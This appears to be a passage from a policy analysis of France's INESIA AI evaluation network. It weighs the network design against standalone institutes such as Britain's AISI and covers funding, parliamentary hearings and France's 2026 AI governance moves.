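At a parliamentary hearing on 2 April 2026, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy chief executive for science, called the evaluation of models and their safety "a very open subject" that was now INESIA's responsibility (Assemblée nationale, *Où va l'IA*, 2026). He added that INESIA was contributing to an evaluation programme that Inria's programme agency had just launched. This is presumably the €13.5 million programme, although LaLIST announced it only six months later. If so, INESIA has at least some input into research that Inria controls.

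The other comment came from Arthur Grimonpont, head of advocacy at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent organisation that would be likely to criticise a weak state institute. He mentioned INESIA only to explain what its British equivalent was. His three recommendations were strict enforcement of EU digital law, safety conditions on large public investments in AI, and a binding treaty against the most dangerous uses and capabilities. None concerned INESIA. He had only a few minutes, so this doesn't show that CeSIA is happy with the design, but CeSIA may well care more about the rules than about which body does the testing.

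Institut Montaigne proposed a French AI Authority before INESIA was created, and its proposal partly supports the network. It wanted an initial evaluation centre to bring together the organisations already working on the subject, and thought this centre could prepare the way for the Authority. INESIA is quite like that initial centre, but France has not created the Authority.

The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, criticized "complex governance" in its November 2025 report on the French AI strategy, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. The phrase describes the strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, which ended two years before INESIA opened, so it does not refer to INESIA's four bodies under two lead offices.

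The Cour des comptes found that the government launched the second phase (2023–2025) without a prior evaluation. The phase's priorities, budget and timetable then changed considerably because public money was short and the government wanted to move funds to generative AI. A body without its own budget line is vulnerable to such changes.

The online essay *Introduction to French AI Policy*, which also predates INESIA, notes that none of the organisers of the Paris summit seemed to expect catastrophic risks from AI in the coming years. Its author feared that the summit would lose much of its focus on safety. This worry concerned only the summit, but INESIA's broad programme, in which severe risks are one subject among many, suggests that the author understood the government's priorities fairly well.

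Other criticism applies to every institute of this kind. In 2024, Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that common evaluation methods are easy to manipulate, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Their examples were red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Reorganising INESIA wouldn't fix this, though Inria's research might help.

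### The case for the network

The government's main argument is that France already had the experts, and the best recent evidence for this comes from ANSSI. In late 2026, several publications reported AI advances on mathematical problems, and within days ANSSI published an opinion on what they meant for cryptography. ANSSI could respond quickly because it has employed cryptographers for years, whereas a new institute would have had to hire them first. But ANSSI didn't need INESIA to do this work and issued the opinion in its own name, so France would have had the opinion anyway.

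The network adds something only when its members do work together that none of them could do alone. For example, to test a model's hacking ability, ANSSI could build the simulated computer network, Inria could design the experiment, LNE could check that the measurements were repeatable, and PEReN could explain the results to regulators. AISI needed an outside security firm and a review by another agency for its cyber range, so even a well-funded standalone institute doesn't have all the necessary skills in house.

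A second argument is that a network is harder to break. ANSSI's Vincent Strubel made this case for cyber defence at the Assemblée nationale in May 2026. He said that a distributed system avoids single points of failure, and that some overlap between services is acceptable if every victim of a cyberattack can find help. This argument applies only partly to AI testing. Cyberattacks have thousands of victims all over the country, so having many teams helps, but there are only a few frontier models, and testing one thoroughly takes a concentrated team.

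Strubel's other example, a committee called C4, is closer to INESIA. The SGDSN already runs C4, which brings together ANSSI, the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the armed forces' cyber command, the defence procurement agency and the foreign ministry. Strubel described C4 as a proven way to share expertise and compare analyses. The SGDSN therefore has practice coordinating bodies that have their own chiefs. But Inria and LNE have more freedom to refuse than C4's members, which are all parts of the state.

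The government also argues that INESIA will build the trust people need to use AI. Indiplomacy quotes Clara Chappaz saying at the launch that the institute would "enable all the people to use AI in confidence". The network's breadth is an advantage for that purpose. Françoise Soulié of Hub France IA, an association that promotes AI in business, told the April hearing that 80% of the AI in use was predictive, not generative. Predictive systems forecast demand or flag suspicious payments, for example. At the same hearing, Erwan de la Porte du Theil, whose association represents smaller companies, called for a label that would screen AI products before companies adopt them. LNE could help design such a label, whereas AISI's work on frontier models would do little to help a small company choose accounting software.

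France also had a strong position in this kind of testing before INESIA. In ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024*, Guillaume Avrin, then the national coordinator for AI, reported that France had succeeded in all five EU tenders for AI testing facilities and was coordinating the only project preparing facilities to check compliance with the EU AI Act. If the EU builds these compliance facilities, French laboratories could gain a regulatory role that no national law could give them.

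Avrin also pointed out that France was the only EU member state in the international network of safety institutes. That seat is useful, but it doesn't support INESIA's design, because France held it before INESIA was created. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, lists Inria and LNE's evaluation centre as the French member. A standalone institute could have taken over the seat just as easily.

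### The case against, and the replies

The most practical objection to INESIA is that it has no single chief or staff. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026. If OpenAI offered INESIA four days with the model, somebody would have to decide who signs the agreement, whose computers to use, which specialists drop their other work and who can see the results. AISI's chief executive can settle most of this in an afternoon, but in France it could require the heads of four organisations and two government offices.

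The four members could agree in advance on a standard contract, a named lead for each kind of test and a reserve of staff who are free at short notice. None of this needs a new law or agency. Having a single chief isn't enough, since CAISI lost two directors in 2026. INESIA would probably gain from a permanent director, but losing that director would hurt it less than such losses hurt CAISI, because the four members would continue their work.

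Slow decisions are a related problem. INESIA took 22 months to publish its first work and AISI took about six, while ANSSI needed only days for its opinion on cryptography. Commenting on published research is much easier than testing a model, so the gap between ANSSI and INESIA exaggerates how much working together slows INESIA down. INESIA's members may also have done work for the SGDSN that they can't publish. Still, 22 months is a long time for members who had already been cooperating for more than a year before the launch. Coordination probably explains much of the delay, as does the lack of dedicated staff.

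In Parliament, Sabine Thillaye, who chaired the May hearing with Strubel, made a similar complaint about cyber and other hybrid threats. She said that the country sometimes reacted too slowly to them and that the responsibilities of its various structures remained poorly defined. Strubel replied that ANSSI works with all the others and sets clear priorities. Thillaye wasn't talking about INESIA, but its members could run into the same difficulty, because the public description of their roles is just as vague.

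It is harder to judge whether the network weakens France's bargaining power with developers. A company that lends out an unreleased model wants to know exactly who will handle it, and four organisations with different security rules are less reassuring than one. But ENISA, a single agency, still needed five months to get access to Claude Mythos 5. The lack of a leading developer at home can't fully explain any weakness either. Britain has Google DeepMind in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American and both cooperate with AISI.

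Mistral is the best test of the French design, because most of the usual obstacles are absent and testing one model before release needn't cost much. Yet INESIA had no public agreement with Mistral when, as Rakt reported, the company released the weights of its most advanced model in autumn 2026. They may have a private one. If not, the likely reasons are that nobody at INESIA is responsible for negotiating one, or that the government hasn't made it a priority.

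Another objection is that the SGDSN's security aims may clash with the DGE's aim of helping French technology companies grow. Alexis Bacot, apparently speaking for the DGE at the April hearing, said that the government's policies were meant to support French suppliers so that users wouldn't turn to more competitive products. If INESIA found that an unreleased Mistral model was unusually good at breaking into networks, the SGDSN might want Mistral to delay the release, while the DGE might worry about damaging the country's leading AI company. If they couldn't agree, the prime minister would have to decide.

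But AISI and CAISI have the same conflict inside a single ministry. AISI's ministry also promotes the British technology industry, and CAISI has explicit instructions to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. In both cases, one minister can settle the conflict privately. In France, each office can at least object to the other's decision. The two French offices are also used to working together. In 2025, a minister told the Assemblée nationale's defence committee that the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE were contributing to the cyber and AI parts of an update to the national strategic review. The French arrangement may slow decisions, but it doesn't clearly make them worse.

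### Which limits come from the design

| Limit | Main cause | Would a standalone institute fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can assign staff from all four members | Network design | Yes |
| Slow joint work | Mostly design, partly money | Mostly |
| Few people who work only on AI evaluation | Money | Only with a bigger budget |
| No right to demand a model | EU law | No |
| Shallow access to closed American models | Developers abroad and US policy, partly design | Partly |
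| No public agreement with Mistral | Design or political choice | Perhaps |

Money is the easiest of these causes to underestimate. Inria's programme has about €3.4 million a year, which would let a standalone institute employ 34 specialists at €100,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Together, INESIA's members can probably offer more expertise than that, even part-time. The network is likely to be the better design at this level of spending, and the case for a standalone institute becomes strong only if France is willing to spend several times as much.

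France could afford to spend more. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* puts planned public investment in AI under France 2030 at €4 billion, and Inria's programme equals about 0.3% of that. The funding problem is also older than INESIA. CFG listed the funding of the earlier Inria–LNE centre as "unclear", while Singapore's equivalent had $37 million to set itself up.

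The design does make the funding problem worse in one way. AISI's chief executive can ask the government for a larger budget and explain what it would buy, but nobody at INESIA has that job. Its members each negotiate their own budgets, and ANSSI, for example, will naturally ask for more incident responders before it asks for people to test AI models.

The legal limit would be the same under any French design, but it may matter less than it seems. Grimonpont told the April hearing that the European Commission had given CeSIA a mandate to evaluate the risks of manipulation by AI. If a small independent organisation can get such work, Inria and LNE should be able to as well. But a mandate like this doesn't necessarily include access to unreleased models.

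### Whether France is changing the design

France made three high-level moves on AI in 2026, and none has visibly changed INESIA's members, leadership or budget.

The first was ARIANE, the digital and AI authority, which the prime minister announced on 30 April. Its name resembles that of the Authority Institut Montaigne wanted, but its job is different. Thillaye described it as a body that would impose security rules on all ministries. Strubel partly corrected this, saying ANSSI would keep setting the state's cybersecurity requirements and checking that ministries follow them. The reform would instead strengthen the department that manages the state's digital systems, so that ministries share more of their technology and have fewer separate applications to protect.

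ARIANE could still affect INESIA indirectly. Strubel said that ANSSI and the new authority would write the state's digital and cybersecurity plan together, which will take up ANSSI's time. In the longer run, simpler systems might need less protection, which could free some of ANSSI's specialists for other work, including AI evaluation.

On 14 October President Macron devoted a whole meeting of the defence council, his main forum for security decisions, to AI. In *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, Loupia (2026) took this as a sign that AI now ranks with nuclear weapons and space. The SGDSN, one of INESIA's two lead offices, was closely involved because it acts as the council's secretariat. The council's meetings are confidential, and the government has announced no decision on INESIA from this one.

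Loupia also contrasts the president's attention with the slow progress in parliament. New security obligations for companies depend on a cybersecurity bill that would put the EU's NIS 2 directive into French law. The National Assembly still hadn't debated the bill in full session almost two years after the EU's deadline. The bill would also give ANSSI a much larger supervisory role. Once it passes, ANSSI will have even fewer people to spare for INESIA unless the government gives it more staff.

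The third move was a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée, the president's office, on 9 November. According to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Macron invited researchers, practitioners and people from industry as part of the Global Tech Thinkers series. The guests may have discussed INESIA, but the meeting led to no public decision about it. A permanent director or a budget line would be a clearer sign of change, and neither would require a new agency.
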